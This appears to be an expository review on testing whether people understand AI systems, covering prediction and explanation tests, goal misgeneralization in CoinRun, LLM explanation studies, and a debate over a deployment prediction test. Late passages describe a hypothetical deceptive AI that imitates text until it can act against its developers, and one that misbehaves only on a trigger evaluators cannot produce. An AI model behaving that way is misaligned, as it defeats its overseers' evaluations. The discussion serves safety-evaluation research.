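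Someone who got 16 out of 20 right and then described the rule as "the trend" was probably not judging the trend of the whole curve. She may have meant that the curve rose inside the highlighted area, which is close to the true rule. Or she may have learned to recognise the two shapes without having a good word for them. Either way, she probably understood the AI better than her description suggests. Baer and colleagues do not settle this, and they note that some participants may have learned to use the heatmap without forming an accurate model of the AI's rule.

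For the feeds, there is direct evidence against the objection. In an earlier study, Popowski and colleagues included an algorithm that ranked posts by likes divided by views, and people predicted it better than the researchers expected. Many of these people described rules unrelated to that ratio. The researchers simulated predictions from the described rules and found that the rules could account for the unexpected accuracy. In a second study, they chose posts so that those rules no longer matched the ranking, and people's accuracy fell. If people had tacitly known the ratio, this change should not have hurt their accuracy much.

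People in the feed experiment used wrong rules that happened to work, whereas at least some people in the curve experiment seem to have used a good rule but described it badly. A table that counts "right predictions, wrong explanation" cannot distinguish these two cases.

### Finding a rule that a person cannot state

One remedy is to ask people to pick a rule from several, because recognising a rule is easier than describing it. Dienes and Berry give an example from research on artificial grammars, in which people study strings of letters that follow hidden rules and then sort new strings into grammatical and ungrammatical ones. People describe these rules poorly. But when Don Dulany and colleagues asked them to mark the part of each string that made it right or wrong, the marked parts predicted almost exactly how well each person sorted the strings.

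David Shanks and Mark St. John, whose criteria Dienes and Berry discuss, proposed two standards for a test of this kind. It must cover the knowledge that produced the person's performance, and it must be sensitive enough to detect everything relevant that she is aware of. A single open question at the end of an experiment easily fails the second standard, since people often recall more when asked again. For the woman who counted words, questions about likes and views fail the first standard, because her success came from neither.

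Asking people to choose the rule from a list has two problems. First, some will choose the right one by luck. If Baer and colleagues had offered five rules, about 7 of the 37 people who did not name the true one would have picked it by guessing. Second, the list can suggest the right answer. A person who never thought of writing quality may see it among the options and realise that it fits the posts she remembers better than her own rule did. Her choice then shows what she knows after seeing the list, which may differ from what she knew while predicting.

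Researchers can also test a description by using it. Robert Mathews and colleagues had people in a grammar experiment write instructions for sorting the strings, then gave the instructions to others who had not studied any strings. The second group did better than chance but worse than the people who wrote the instructions. In a similar experiment that Dienes and Berry report, a computer followed the rules people had written down and sorted 53% of the strings correctly, while the people themselves had sorted 63% correctly. The ten-point gap reflects knowledge that they used but did not write down.

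The same comparison would be easy to make for AI systems. Suppose a participant correctly predicts 87% of a system's outputs, and a computer applying her stated rule to the same items also gets 87%. Her description then accounts for her score, and if the system uses a different rule, she has been using a proxy. If the computer gets only 55% with her rule, she knows something she left out. Coders don't have to judge whether a description is close enough to the truth, but the description has to be precise enough for a computer to follow.

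A third clue, which doesn't depend on what people write, is which pairs they get wrong. For example, a person predicting the feed that ranks by writing quality may be using the toxicity rule, which gives the same answer on about 17 pairs out of 20. Suppose she gets 17 right, and her three mistakes are on exactly the three pairs where the rules disagree. If she knew the true rule and made three random slips, the chance of this would be 1 in 1,140, because there are 1,140 ways to choose three pairs out of 20. If she gets those three pairs right and makes her mistakes elsewhere, she is probably not using the toxicity rule, even if she writes that she is.

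This works only if the researcher has thought of the rule the person is using. It also requires pairs on which the rules disagree, and there were none for likes and replies.

### Asking for an answer and a reason

*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a large review of research on explanation, recommends combining prediction tasks with interviews after the experiment. But interviews are slow, and their results are hard to compare. Science teachers have a quicker method, the two-tier question, which asks for an answer and then for the reason behind it, usually with several reasons to choose from. In 1988 David Treagust, a researcher in science education, described how to build these questions, using mistakes that students actually make as the wrong reasons.

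A teacher might ask whether London is warmer in June or December, and then why. Nearly everyone will answer "June". Some will choose the correct reason, that the days are longer and the sun is higher in the sky. Others will say that the Earth is closer to the sun in June, although it is then near its farthest point. If the teacher asked only the first question, both groups would get full marks.

A two-tier question about a feed would show two posts, ask which one ranks higher, and then ask whether the reason is that it has more likes, has more replies, is newer or is less toxic. The researcher can base the incorrect options on what earlier participants wrote. Popowski and colleagues found that 44% of people whose algorithm did not use likes, replies or other engagement figures thought that it did. Another 19% wrongly mentioned the time of posting, and 17% political leaning.

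Each question has four possible outcomes, because the prediction and the reason can each be right or wrong. The last column below sorts the 51 people who saw fully correct heatmaps into the same four groups, counting 16 or more correct trials as a right prediction and a correct description as a right reason. A true two-tier test would instead pair a prediction with a reason for every item.

| Prediction | Reason | Possible explanations | People in the curve experiment |
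|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | She knows the rule, or she picked the right reason by luck | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | She uses a proxy rule, or knows the rule and describes it badly | 11 |
| Wrong | Right | She knows the rule but misapplies it, or repeats it without following it | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | She has a wrong rule that does not work, or no rule | 26 |

Pairing the questions also makes it harder to score well by guessing. A person who guesses which of two posts ranks higher is right half the time. If she must also guess the right reason out of four, she gets both right one time in eight.

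The questions on a school test cover different topics, and each has its own reason. A feed has one rule for all its pairs, so participants who have seen the list of reasons can try each one on the remaining pairs. The experimenter should therefore give an ordinary prediction test first, save the paired questions for the end, and stop participants from changing a prediction after they have read the reasons.

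Asking people for their reasons during the task can change how well they predict. In Berry and Broadbent's experiments, talking aloud while running the system made no difference on its own, but it improved control among people who had also received verbal instruction. Asking for a running commentary may therefore improve the performance that the experimenter is trying to measure.

### Faults of explanation tests

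Some people write better than others, and some rules are easier to describe. "Most likes on top" is easy to write, but describing a bump in a curve takes more effort, and a participant paid a few pounds for the session has little reason to make that effort. Researchers who compare explanations of two systems may therefore mistake a difference in how easily people can describe the systems for a difference in how well people understand them.

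People can also describe an algorithm correctly by repeating a common belief. Many people say that social media algorithms reward engagement, and 44% of Popowski and colleagues' participants said so about algorithms that didn't. Someone who says this about a feed sorted by likes is more or less right, but she might have said it about any feed, so her description is weak evidence that she learned anything from this one. Researchers can check by asking people what they expect before they see the feed, and counting only rules that differ from that first guess as evidence of learning.

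Vague answers cause the opposite problem. One participant thought the ranking had "something to do with" views, retweets, the date and whether a post mentioned Trump or Biden. Some combination of these features would fit almost any ranking, so the answer is hard to refute, but nobody could use it to rank two posts. More than 50 people said they had added features to their rule after it failed on a practice question, but very few said how the features combined. A coder who gives partial credit for each correct feature will reward people for making long lists.

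Coders also make mistakes. The two who read the descriptions of the curves at first disagreed on 27 out of 200, and settled these by discussion. There were only 23 high scorers, so if the coders wrongly judged three of the 11 who apparently did not know the rule, the share who did know it would rise from 52% to 65%.

Participants may also explain the display they were shown instead of the system behind it. In the curve experiment, 23 people wrote only about the heatmap, for instance that the AI "focused on the hot areas". This is true, since the heatmap was meant to show where the AI had looked, but it doesn't identify what the AI looked for. A heatmap in the wrong place could also mislead people who read it correctly. If it highlighted a slope and a person wrote that the AI used slopes, the coders had to mark the answer wrong because slopes did not separate the two classes.

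Such a mistake harms users of real systems as much as one they make themselves. But a researcher who wants to fix it needs to know where it came from, so she could ask separately what the heatmap showed and what the AI used.

### Why self-ratings do not help

Baer and colleagues asked people to rate themselves on five statements such as "I understand how the AI works". These ratings correlated with prediction accuracy at 0.24 at most, so differences in the ratings account for no more than about 6% of the differences in accuracy. Answers to the five statements correlated with one another at 0.65 to 0.83, so people seem to have formed a general opinion of the explanations and applied it to every statement.

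The correlation between ratings and accuracy was weak overall, but it differed between the groups. With fully correct heatmaps, it was between 0.28 and 0.43, which is modest but useful. With worse heatmaps, it was mostly close to zero. Even with correct heatmaps, the ratings of people who scored below 16 were almost unrelated to how well they predicted. So the ratings worked best for people who already understood the task, and the researchers could learn little from the ratings of those who might have needed help.

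People who misunderstood the AI often thought they understood it. In the group with a 70% overlap, average accuracy was close to chance, but 40% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the group with fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed, although only 27% could name the rule and 45% predicted well.

The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found something similar with everyday objects in 2002. They asked people to rate how well they understood things such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out step by step how each one worked. People lowered their ratings after trying to explain. They had mistaken familiarity with the objects for knowledge of the mechanism, and noticed only when they had to produce the details. A researcher who does use self-ratings should therefore collect them after the explanation test.

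People can also underrate what they know. *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of research on what people know without realising it, describes a small experiment with artificial grammars. When participants said they were literally guessing, they still sorted 65% of the strings correctly, compared with 50% by chance. Someone who learns a system this way may say she has no idea how it works and still predict it fairly well.

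## Transfer tests that separate rival models

Explanation tests depend on what people can put into words. Transfer tests avoid this by asking only for predictions, under conditions that differ in kind from those a person learned on. The researcher changes the inputs, the system's settings or the task, so a rule that worked only under the old conditions should start to fail.

### Four grades of transfer

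Suppose someone has learned to predict a feed that ranks political posts by likes. A researcher can then change one of four things.

| What changes | Example | What a pass rules out | Who could still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the items | New pairs of posts from the same week | Memory of particular pairs, and rules that fitted the practice pairs by chance | Anyone whose proxy rule usually agrees with the system |
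| The kind of input | Posts about sport, or posts with many likes but few replies | Proxy rules that depended on correlations in the old posts | Anyone whose proxy rule also works for the new posts |
| The system's settings | The same posts, after the operator makes recent likes count double | A fixed list of inputs and outputs | Someone who knows what each setting does but not how |
| The task | Making a low-ranked post rise, or finding out why week-old posts have started to come top | Knowledge that works only for prediction | Someone who succeeds by trial and error |

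A test that changes only the items is an ordinary prediction test, the weakest form of transfer. A person can pass it by interpolation, expecting a new post to do about as well as similar posts she has already seen. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) made interpolation harder by including phrases in the test questions that did not appear in the examples its predictors learned from.

Changing a system's settings can reveal a lack of understanding that new inputs can't. Someone who has memorised all 1,024 outputs of a small system with ten inputs will never meet an unfamiliar combination. But if the operator makes one input count double and tells her so, her memorised table is out of date and gives her no way to correct it. The same method works for beliefs about chatbots. If a company switches off its chatbot's web search, a user who thinks the model looks everything up in a store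 of facts will expect its references to stay as accurate as before.

A new task is not always harder than a prediction test. In the sugar-factory experiments, practice made people better at steering the factory but no better at predicting its output. The researcher can rule out trial and error by letting a participant make only one change to a post before the system is run.

A failed transfer test is harder to interpret than a passed one. The person may have had the wrong rule, or may have had the right one and not seen how to apply it. The system may also treat the new inputs differently. For example, a language model that ranks political posts by how angry they are might rank sports posts by something else, so a person who fails to predict the sports rankings may still have been right about how the model ranks political posts.

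### Siegler's balance scale

In 1976, the psychologist Robert Siegler showed how much a researcher can learn by choosing the right test items. He used a balance scale with evenly spaced pegs along each arm. The experimenter put weights on the pegs while a support held the arms still, and the child predicted whether the scale would tip left, tip right, or balance.

Siegler proposed four rules that children might follow. A child might look only at the number of weights. She might look at distance too, but only when the weights are equal. She might always consider both, and guess when one side has more weight and the other has more distance. Or she might multiply weight by distance on each side and compare the results, which is correct. Each rule predicts a different pattern of right answers:

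| Problem | Weight only | Distance breaks ties | Guesses in conflicts | Multiplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More weight on one side, equal distance | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Equal weight, more distance on one side | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Conflict; the side with more weight goes down | 100% | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| Conflict; the side with more distance goes down | 0% | 0% | 33% | 100% |
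| Conflict; the scale balances | 0% | 0% | 33% | 100% |

An item is diagnostic for two rival models if they predict different outputs on it. Problems with equal weights distinguish children who look only at weight from those who use distance to break ties, but problems with equal distances do not distinguish between any of the four rules.

Siegler asked children to predict which way a balance scale would tip. In some problems, one side had more weight but the other side's weight was farther from the center. When the heavier side went down in these conflict problems, children who considered only weight got the answer right, but children who had learned that distance also matters could get it wrong. Siegler found that older children did worse than the youngest on these problems. A total score can therefore rank a child who understands less above one who understands more. If half the test is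 these problems and the other half has equal distances, a child who considers only weight scores 100%, while one who guesses among the three possible outcomes in conflicts averages 67%.

Critics objected that the method can find only the rules the tester has listed. Friedrich Wilkening and Norman Anderson argued in 1982 that it could misclassify children who combine weight and distance in some other way, such as adding them. Suppose the left side has four weights on the second peg and the right side has two weights on the third. Multiplying gives 8 against 6 and adding gives 6 against 5, so both rules predict that the left side goes down. If all the conflict problems are like this, a child who adds will give the same answers as one who multiplies. Three weights on the second peg against one on the fifth would distinguish them, because multiplying gives 6 against 5 and adding gives 5 against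 6. But a researcher who has not thought of adding has no reason to include that problem.

A pattern of answers that fits a rule also doesn't prove that anyone is following a rule. In 1989 James McClelland trained a small neural network on balance-scale problems. Its answers went through stages much like Siegler's, although nobody had programmed the rules into it. Siegler's method shows which rule best describes a child's answers, but we need further evidence to tell whether the child uses that rule to reach them.

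### How strongly a diagnostic pair favours one theory

The feed makes the arithmetic simple. Suppose that it ranks posts by likes, and a researcher wants to know whether a person thinks it goes by likes or by replies. She chooses a pair in which one post has more likes and the other has more replies. Suppose also that people apply their theory correctly 95% of the time and slip 5% of the time. Someone with the likes theory then gets this pair right with probability 0.95, and someone with the replies theory gets it right only by slipping, with probability 0.05:

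0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19

One correct answer therefore favours the likes theory by 19 to 1. If slips are independent, the ratios multiply, so five correct answers favour it by 19⁵, or about 2.5 million to 1. Each wrong answer divides the ratio by 19, so four right and one wrong favour it by 19³, or about 6,900 to 1. Even if a thousand people held the replies theory for every one who held the likes theory, the odds would be about 2,500 to 1 that someone with five correct answers held the likes theory.

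On pairs where the post with more likes also has more replies, both theories give the right answer with probability 0.95. The ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.95 = 1, and multiplying by 1 changes nothing, so even 2,000 such pairs provide less evidence about which theory the person holds than a single pair on which the theories disagree.

The figure of 2.5 million applies only to the comparison between the likes and replies theories. Five correct answers favor the likes theory over guessing by only about 25 to 1, because a person who guesses gets all five pairs right with probability 1/32. A person who thinks the feed ranks posts by views may do as well as someone with the true theory if the posts with more likes also had more views. This is the same objection raised against Siegler. A researcher can test several rival theories with one pair if the post with more likes has fewer replies, retweets and views.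 Such posts are rare, and if she writes them herself, she is testing people on posts that may never appear in the feed.

The strength of this evidence also depends on assumptions about slips. If people slip independently 20% of the time, one correct answer favors their holding the true theory by 4 to 1, and five favor it by about 1,000 to 1. But slips may not be independent. Someone who mistakes the reply icon for the like icon will get all five pairs wrong while holding the true theory.

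A person's score on diagnostic pairs should not be used to measure how well she predicts posts in ordinary use. Someone using the replies theory would get about 5% of these pairs right, but she might still predict most of the posts in her own feed.

### The moved coin

Researchers who watch an AI agent face the same problem when they try to predict its behavior. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent so that it gets more reward. The agents played CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. The coin was at the far right end of every training level, next to a wall.

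Anyone watching a trained agent on these levels could have predicted its route by assuming that it was seeking the coin. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. "It seeks the coin" and "it moves right" had predicted the same behaviour in every training level, so moving the coin was the first test that could distinguish them.

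A third theory, that the agent was heading for the wall, also fitted the agent's behavior. To test this, the researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. An agent whose goal was to be at the wall should have stopped there or come back to it. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and each time it went through and kept moving right.

The part of the agent that chose its moves and the part that estimated how much reward was coming relied on conflicting proxies. The estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference to them. Someone who saw only the agent's moves would have learned nothing about the second proxy.

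Asking whether the agent will get the coin can hide the error even after the coin has moved. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way collected the moved coin in 59% of levels. A baseline agent managed 55.5%, and the paper suggests that the trained agent's lead may come only from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. Suppose a coin-seeking agent would get the coin 95% of the time. One success would then favour coin-seeking by only 1.6 to 1 (0.95 ÷ 0.59), while one failure would favour the rival theory by about 8 to 1 (0.41 ÷ 0.05). A better question would be where the agent will go after it passes the coin.

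More varied training can remove the ambiguity. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour when the coin moved. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of a level could find them anywhere in the level.

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Watching it during training could not have revealed this preference, because the goal had always been both yellow and a line. But someone who knew the training levels could have seen that they didn't show whether the agent was following color or shape, and could have worked out which test would.

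### Predicting a language model's next answer

Most transfer tests on language models use counterfactual simulation, and in many of them the predictor sees the model's explanation of its first answer. A good explanation should reveal something about how the model decides, and so help the predictor anticipate its answers to other questions.

Chen and colleagues ran an early version of this test with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Human annotators read an explanation and judged what answer, if any, it implied for a related yes/no question. On questions that take several steps of factual reasoning, the models gave the implied answer 77% to 84% of the time. GPT-4 explained, for example, that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people there seldom eat pork, but answered that pork belly would not be hard to find. People's ratings of how plausible an explanation was had almost no correlation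 (about 0.02) with whether it led to correct predictions.

The figure of about 80% is hard to interpret because the study did not test people without the explanations. The models answered 76% of the original questions correctly. If the related questions were equally hard and a person's errors were independent of the models' errors, someone who ignored the explanations but knew 90% of the answers would match about 71% of the models' answers.

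*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to longer outputs, where nobody can predict the exact wording. The researchers used GPT-4 Turbo to split each of its explanations into small pieces, such as "include the key event". Annotators then checked how many of the pieces appeared in the model's output for a new input. For news summaries the share was 81% or 89%, depending on whether the model explained itself before or after writing. For medical suggestions it was 51% or 59%. When the researchers made the model follow its original explanation, every piece appeared, so they attribute the low medical figures to the model's failure to do what it had described. But annotators judged that GPT-4 Turbo had split only 57% of the medical explanations correctly, compared with 96% of the news ones, which may account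 for some of the gap. Also, even without an explanation, most people would expect a news summary to include the key event.

Mills and colleagues addressed both weaknesses. Their questions had no objectively correct answers, so a predictor could not do well just by knowing the subject, and they included a control without explanations. The questions covered 12 topics, such as moral dilemmas and hiring decisions. GPT-4 predicted the probability that a system would answer "yes" to a new question after seeing the system's answers to ten similar questions, with or without explanations.

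The error measure was Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted and actual probabilities match. Without explanations, the average error was 0.10 for the small language model Flan-Alpaca and 0.08 for Vicuna, another small model. With four kinds of explanation, including the models' own reasoning and lists of influential words, the errors were 0.09 to 0.10 for Flan-Alpaca and 0.08 to 0.10 for Vicuna. On average, no kind was reliably better than giving no explanation. GPT-4 could use a good explanation, however. For an artificial system with a simple formula, a rough description of the formula cut the error from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights cut it to 0.16. Flan-Alpaca and Vicuna date from 2023 and were small even then, so their results are weak evidence about what newer models can explain.

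Newer models do better on a narrower task. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, most of them drawn from real records such as those of heart patients or bank customers. The two cases in a pair differed in only one or two features. Five language models, some of them also among the 18, made the predictions, and the researchers measured how much of the possible improvement an explanation delivered:

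normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06 ÷ 0.20 = 30%. Explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains of 11% to 37%, or about 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy.

A helpful explanation need not come from the system it explains. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer but had no access to the original system's workings. The gain for the GPT-5 family fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%, and the other four families lost even less, so between 88% and 95% of the benefit remained. The researchers take the small loss as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves. The benefit that remained matters more for judging a person's mental model, because it shows that a plausible account produced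 without access to the system's workings can improve predictions almost as much as the system's own.

In 5% to 15% of cases, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a vehicle continue and kill four men when swerving would have killed four women, and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Both choices fit a rule of sparing the women, but the stated principle fits only the first, so the swapped case distinguishes between the two.

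Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, used messier cases. They collected odd behaviour from models' conversations, edited the prompts and measured what changed. They asked one model to choose two shows from a list of 14, and it picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses. In its written reasoning, it mentioned the show's popularity. But the show was first in the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it only 4 times in 30. The theory that the model chose by popularity and the theory that it chose by list position had both fitted every earlier response, and moving the show separated them, as moving the coin had done in the earlier case.

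They then used the results of these experiments to train models to explain such behaviour, and tested whether the explanations helped other language models predict the effect of further edits. Explanations from untrained models did not help. Those from trained models helped the weaker predictors but made the strongest ones worse. The trained models confidently described specific edits that they said would change their behaviour, and they were often wrong. These errors did little harm to weak predictors, which had fewer correct predictions to begin with. Strong predictors could already predict well from the conversation alone, and the explanations sometimes led them to abandon a correct answer. The researchers suggest that Mayne and colleagues got better results because their models explained decisions about tidy records, not odd behaviour in open-ended conversations.

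### When the predictor is a language model

Many of these studies used language models as predictors because people are slow and expensive, but the results may not carry over to people. If a model predicts better with an explanation than without one, the explanation contained something useful to that model, though a person may not be able to use it. Chen and colleagues give the extreme case of an "explanation" that consists of the system's weights. A computer could run them and predict every output, but a person reading them would learn almost nothing.

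In Hong and Roth's study, people and language models predicted GPT-4's answers to the same kinds of changed question. The 28 people were right 61.4% of the time without GPT-4's explanations and 63.4% with them, a gain of about 14 answers in 700 that could easily be due to chance. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Explanations raised a stronger model judge's accuracy by about 15 percentage points and a weaker one's by about 31. Some of the difference between people and models may come from the scoring, since a model judge could decline to predict when it had too little information, while people always had to guess. On the questions that people answered, the model judge's predictions matched theirs about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for two coin flips.

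The people's scores also depended heavily on how the question was changed. Without explanations, they got 82% right when the change replaced one quantity word with another, such as "all" with "some", but only 36% right when it reversed an assumption in the question. Some participants expected the system to repeat its first answer. This proxy rule works well when the change hardly matters but often fails otherwise, which would explain a score below chance.

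In Chen and colleagues' study, by contrast, GPT-4 agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another. Those annotators had to pass a qualifying exam and then judge what an explanation logically implied, a judgement a language model can make in much the same way. Hong and Roth's participants had to guess what a system would do, and could use hunches, habits or their own knowledge of the subject, so GPT-4's agreement with people on the first task doesn't guarantee agreement on the second.

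Testing explanations on a model can also understate how much they help people. Mills and colleagues gave ten people some of the same prediction tasks as GPT-4. Explanations made no clear difference overall for either, but GPT-4 predicted better than the people on almost every topic. On hiring decisions, some explanations helped the people but not GPT-4, which already predicted well without them. So explanations that don't help a strong model may still help people, and explanations that greatly help a weak model may help people less.

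A model's success at prediction also doesn't show that it has grasped the system's reasoning. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models on the same 23,944 examples of how one of them reacted to edited prompts. The other model learned to predict those reactions as well as the model that had produced them. Both seem to have relied on what the examples contained. A person who read thousands of such examples might improve in the same way, but nobody in these studies tested this.

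In studies of human understanding, a model is most useful for trying out a test. It can show which questions are too easy and which explanations contain useful information. Researchers still have to test people to learn whether people find that information.

### Mechanisms with identical outputs

Better test items cannot remove every ambiguity. Suppose two programs add up the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. One adds them one at a time, and the other calculates *n*(*n* + 1)/2. Both give the same answer for every *n*, so no test of their outputs can show which program a person is predicting, or whether she is right about how it works.

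Researchers who evaluate explanations sometimes assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) discusses this assumption, which Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg identified in 2020. The two adding programs are a counterexample to the "only if" part. The "if" part fails for language models that choose tokens at random, since the same model can give different answers to the same question. Comparing how often each answer occurs avoids the problem with randomness, but two different mechanisms can also produce the same frequencies.

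The limit applies to a fixed system that people judge only by its outputs. Changing the system can sometimes distinguish mechanisms that no input can. Suppose a fault makes every addition come out 1 too high. For *n* = 100, the program that adds one number at a time makes 99 additions and gives 5,149. The program with the formula makes one and gives 5,100. A person who knows how her program works can predict which wrong answer it will give. A researcher could also tell the programs apart by measuring how long each one takes.

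Many mechanisms look indistinguishable only because nobody has tested them on an input that would separate them. The misleading explanations of the bail classifier matched it on about 98% of real defendants, but a researcher could invent pairs of defendants who differ only in race and see whether the classifier treats them differently. Langosco and colleagues cite Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh's distinction between two reasons observers may be unable to identify an agent's goal. Sometimes they have never seen a situation in which the candidate goals lead to different behaviour, and moving the coin creates one. In other cases the goals lead to the same behaviour everywhere, as when one agent gets 10 points for a coin, another gets 20, and both try to get as many points as possible.

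People can predict those two agents without telling them apart, and a person who only wants the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 can use either program. Similarly, a user of a feed or a chatbot doesn't need to know which mechanism it uses, provided that the possible mechanisms agree on everything she will ever ask of it. That agreement is hard to establish because most systems have so many possible inputs that even a long test leaves nearly all of them untried. Companies also update their products, and two mechanisms that gave the same outputs before an update may differ after it.

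An engineer who has to repair the system needs to separate the rival models, because a fix for one mechanism may not work for the other. A neuroscientist who models a brain circuit to find out how it works also needs to separate them. She could not settle for a model that gives the right outputs through a different mechanism, even if the difference never affected a prediction.

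## Whether strict enough prediction would require understanding

Proxy rules can earn high scores partly because most prediction tests ask for coarse answers and allow several mistakes. One response is to make the test so demanding that nobody could pass it without understanding the system. *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?* (Turner, 2023) proposed such a test for language models.

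### Turner's test

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, proposed requiring developers to pass a prediction test before deploying a powerful model. A government would give the developer hundreds of varied prompts, with new ones for each attempt. For each prompt, the developer would have to predict the probabilities the model assigns to the most likely next tokens, without running the model. She could use other AI systems to help only if she could predict their outputs to the same standard.

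Turner suggested a fixed limit on the average error in log probabilities but gave no formula. One simple version is

error = |log₂(predicted probability ÷ actual probability)|

An error of 1 then means that the prediction was out by a factor of two, and an error of 2 means a factor of four. Here is an invented example with two prompts:

| Prompt | Next token | Actual | Predicted | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
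| The train to London was | late | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| | full | 20% | 10% | 1 |
| | early | 5% | 10% | 1 |
| My favourite colour is | blue | 32% | 32% | 0 |
| | green | 16% | 8% | 1 |
| | red | 4% | 16% | 2 |

The average error is 5/6, or about 0.83. The developer passes if the limit is 1. She fails if it is 0.5, which allows her to be off by a factor of about 1.4. In an ordinary prediction test she would get full marks, because she named the most likely token for both prompts.

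Turner knew the test was extremely strict and did not think it was ready for use. He doubted anyone could pass it without serious effort, even for a toy network with two layers and 6.3 million parameters. A regulator could start with a loose limit and tighten it over time. He rejected an easier version in which developers would predict only which algorithm a model would write in a coding task, because he thought it was far too easy.

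Passing the test would show that the model was predictable, not that it was safe. When a commenter pointed out that a developer could pass by correctly predicting harmful outputs, Turner agreed and said he meant the test to cover only predictability.

### Why a pass might show understanding

Turner's argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Nobody can precisely predict a network's next-token probabilities over a wide range of prompts without modelling its internal structure.
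2. Modelling that structure is a large part of understanding the network.
3. This understanding carries over to the situations that matter for safety.
4. So a developer who passes the test understands the network well enough to foresee what it will do in those situations.

Turner supported the first step with an analogy. Language models seem to learn to predict text partly by building internal models of the world that the text describes. People who learn to predict a language model should likewise end up with a partial mental model of it. He called this a hunch and expected it to fail if the error limit was too loose or the prompts were too similar.

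### Knowing the text instead of the model

Another alignment researcher, Evan Hubinger, had objected to prediction tests a few months earlier in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023). He argued that a developer who wanted to predict a language model would probably do best to study web text and practise guessing the next word. The model has learned to continue such text, so she could predict many of its outputs without knowing anything about its internal structure. Similarly, a user who knows the capital of France can predict that a chatbot will answer "Paris" without knowing how the chatbot works.

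In the comments on Turner's post, Hubinger illustrated the objection with an extreme case, a superintelligent AI that has its own goal and predicts text only because doing so serves that goal for now. The AI predicts text almost perfectly, so a developer can forecast its outputs by working out what text would come next. Her accuracy depends on how well she knows text, and the AI's goal doesn't affect it. Once the AI has a good opportunity to act against her, it stops imitating text and her predictions fail.

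Turner replied that knowledge of text would reduce a developer's error only to a certain point, and that to reduce it further she would have to learn about the model itself. He also suspected that exact probabilities reveal something about an AI's internal structure even when it is pretending, though he was very unsure how much. He conceded that a range of algorithms would produce probabilities within any given error limit, and that 200 prompts might not narrow the range enough.

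Turner is right that someone who knew only the training text could not meet a tight enough limit, since two models trained on similar text still give somewhat different probabilities. But nobody knows how tight the limit would have to be, and the answer may change. If models' probabilities get closer to the true frequencies of words, they also get closer to one another, so less of each model's output is peculiar to it. A limit tight enough to force developers to study a weak model might then be too loose to make them study a strong one.

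Web text is a poorer guide to what chatbots write because of their further training. But a developer could instead study thousands of a chatbot's conversations and learn its style and habits without learning what produces them.

### Helpers and parts

Hubinger's other shortcut was to train a similar model and see what it does, like the person who runs a copy of the system on her laptop. Turner's ban on tools whose outputs the developer can't predict is meant to prevent this. Before using the second model, the developer would have to predict its outputs, which is as hard as the original task.

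One commenter raised a possible loophole in the ban. A neural network consists of simple operations, such as multiplying numbers by a table of weights and replacing negative results with zero. A person can predict each operation separately, so each might count as a permitted helper, and a developer could rebuild the model by chaining enough of them together. This did not worry Turner, who had already suggested that the rule should cover combinations of helpers, because understanding a system's parts does not generally mean understanding the whole.

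The same point weakens the inference from modelling a network's structure to understanding it, since a person could work through every calculation without knowing why the network gave its output. Turner must therefore mean a model that is simpler than the network and still predicts it precisely. Such a model may not exist. Chirimuuta doubted that one existed for some brain circuits, and if large language models are similar, every developer would fail the test, including those who understood their model as well as anyone could.

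Turner himself mentioned that a company might know how important parts of its model work but not see what follows from the design, and so fail to notice that the model becomes dangerous when it generates long stretches of text. He thought this relatively unlikely.

### From tested prompts to dangerous situations

Hubinger's most serious objection is that there is no clear reason why someone who can predict a model on ordinary tasks should also be able to predict whether it will turn against its users. Nobody can test the second ability directly. He explained part of the difficulty in *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023). Some evidence is easy to check but very hard to produce, such as the prime factors of a particular huge number. An AI that misbehaved only after seeing such evidence would behave well in every test, because the testers could not produce it.

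Averaging over prompts makes the problem worse. Suppose a developer's predictions for one prompt out of 300 are wrong by a factor of 1,000 for every scored token. Under the formula above, that prompt adds only about 10/300, or 0.03, to her average error, which would hardly affect the result. Hubinger wrote in a follow-up comment that a test of understanding should concern the worst case and should not depend on one narrow range of inputs. Turner allowed for giving extra weight to important prompts, such as attempts to turn the model into an autonomous agent, but a regulator can do this only for prompts she has thought of.

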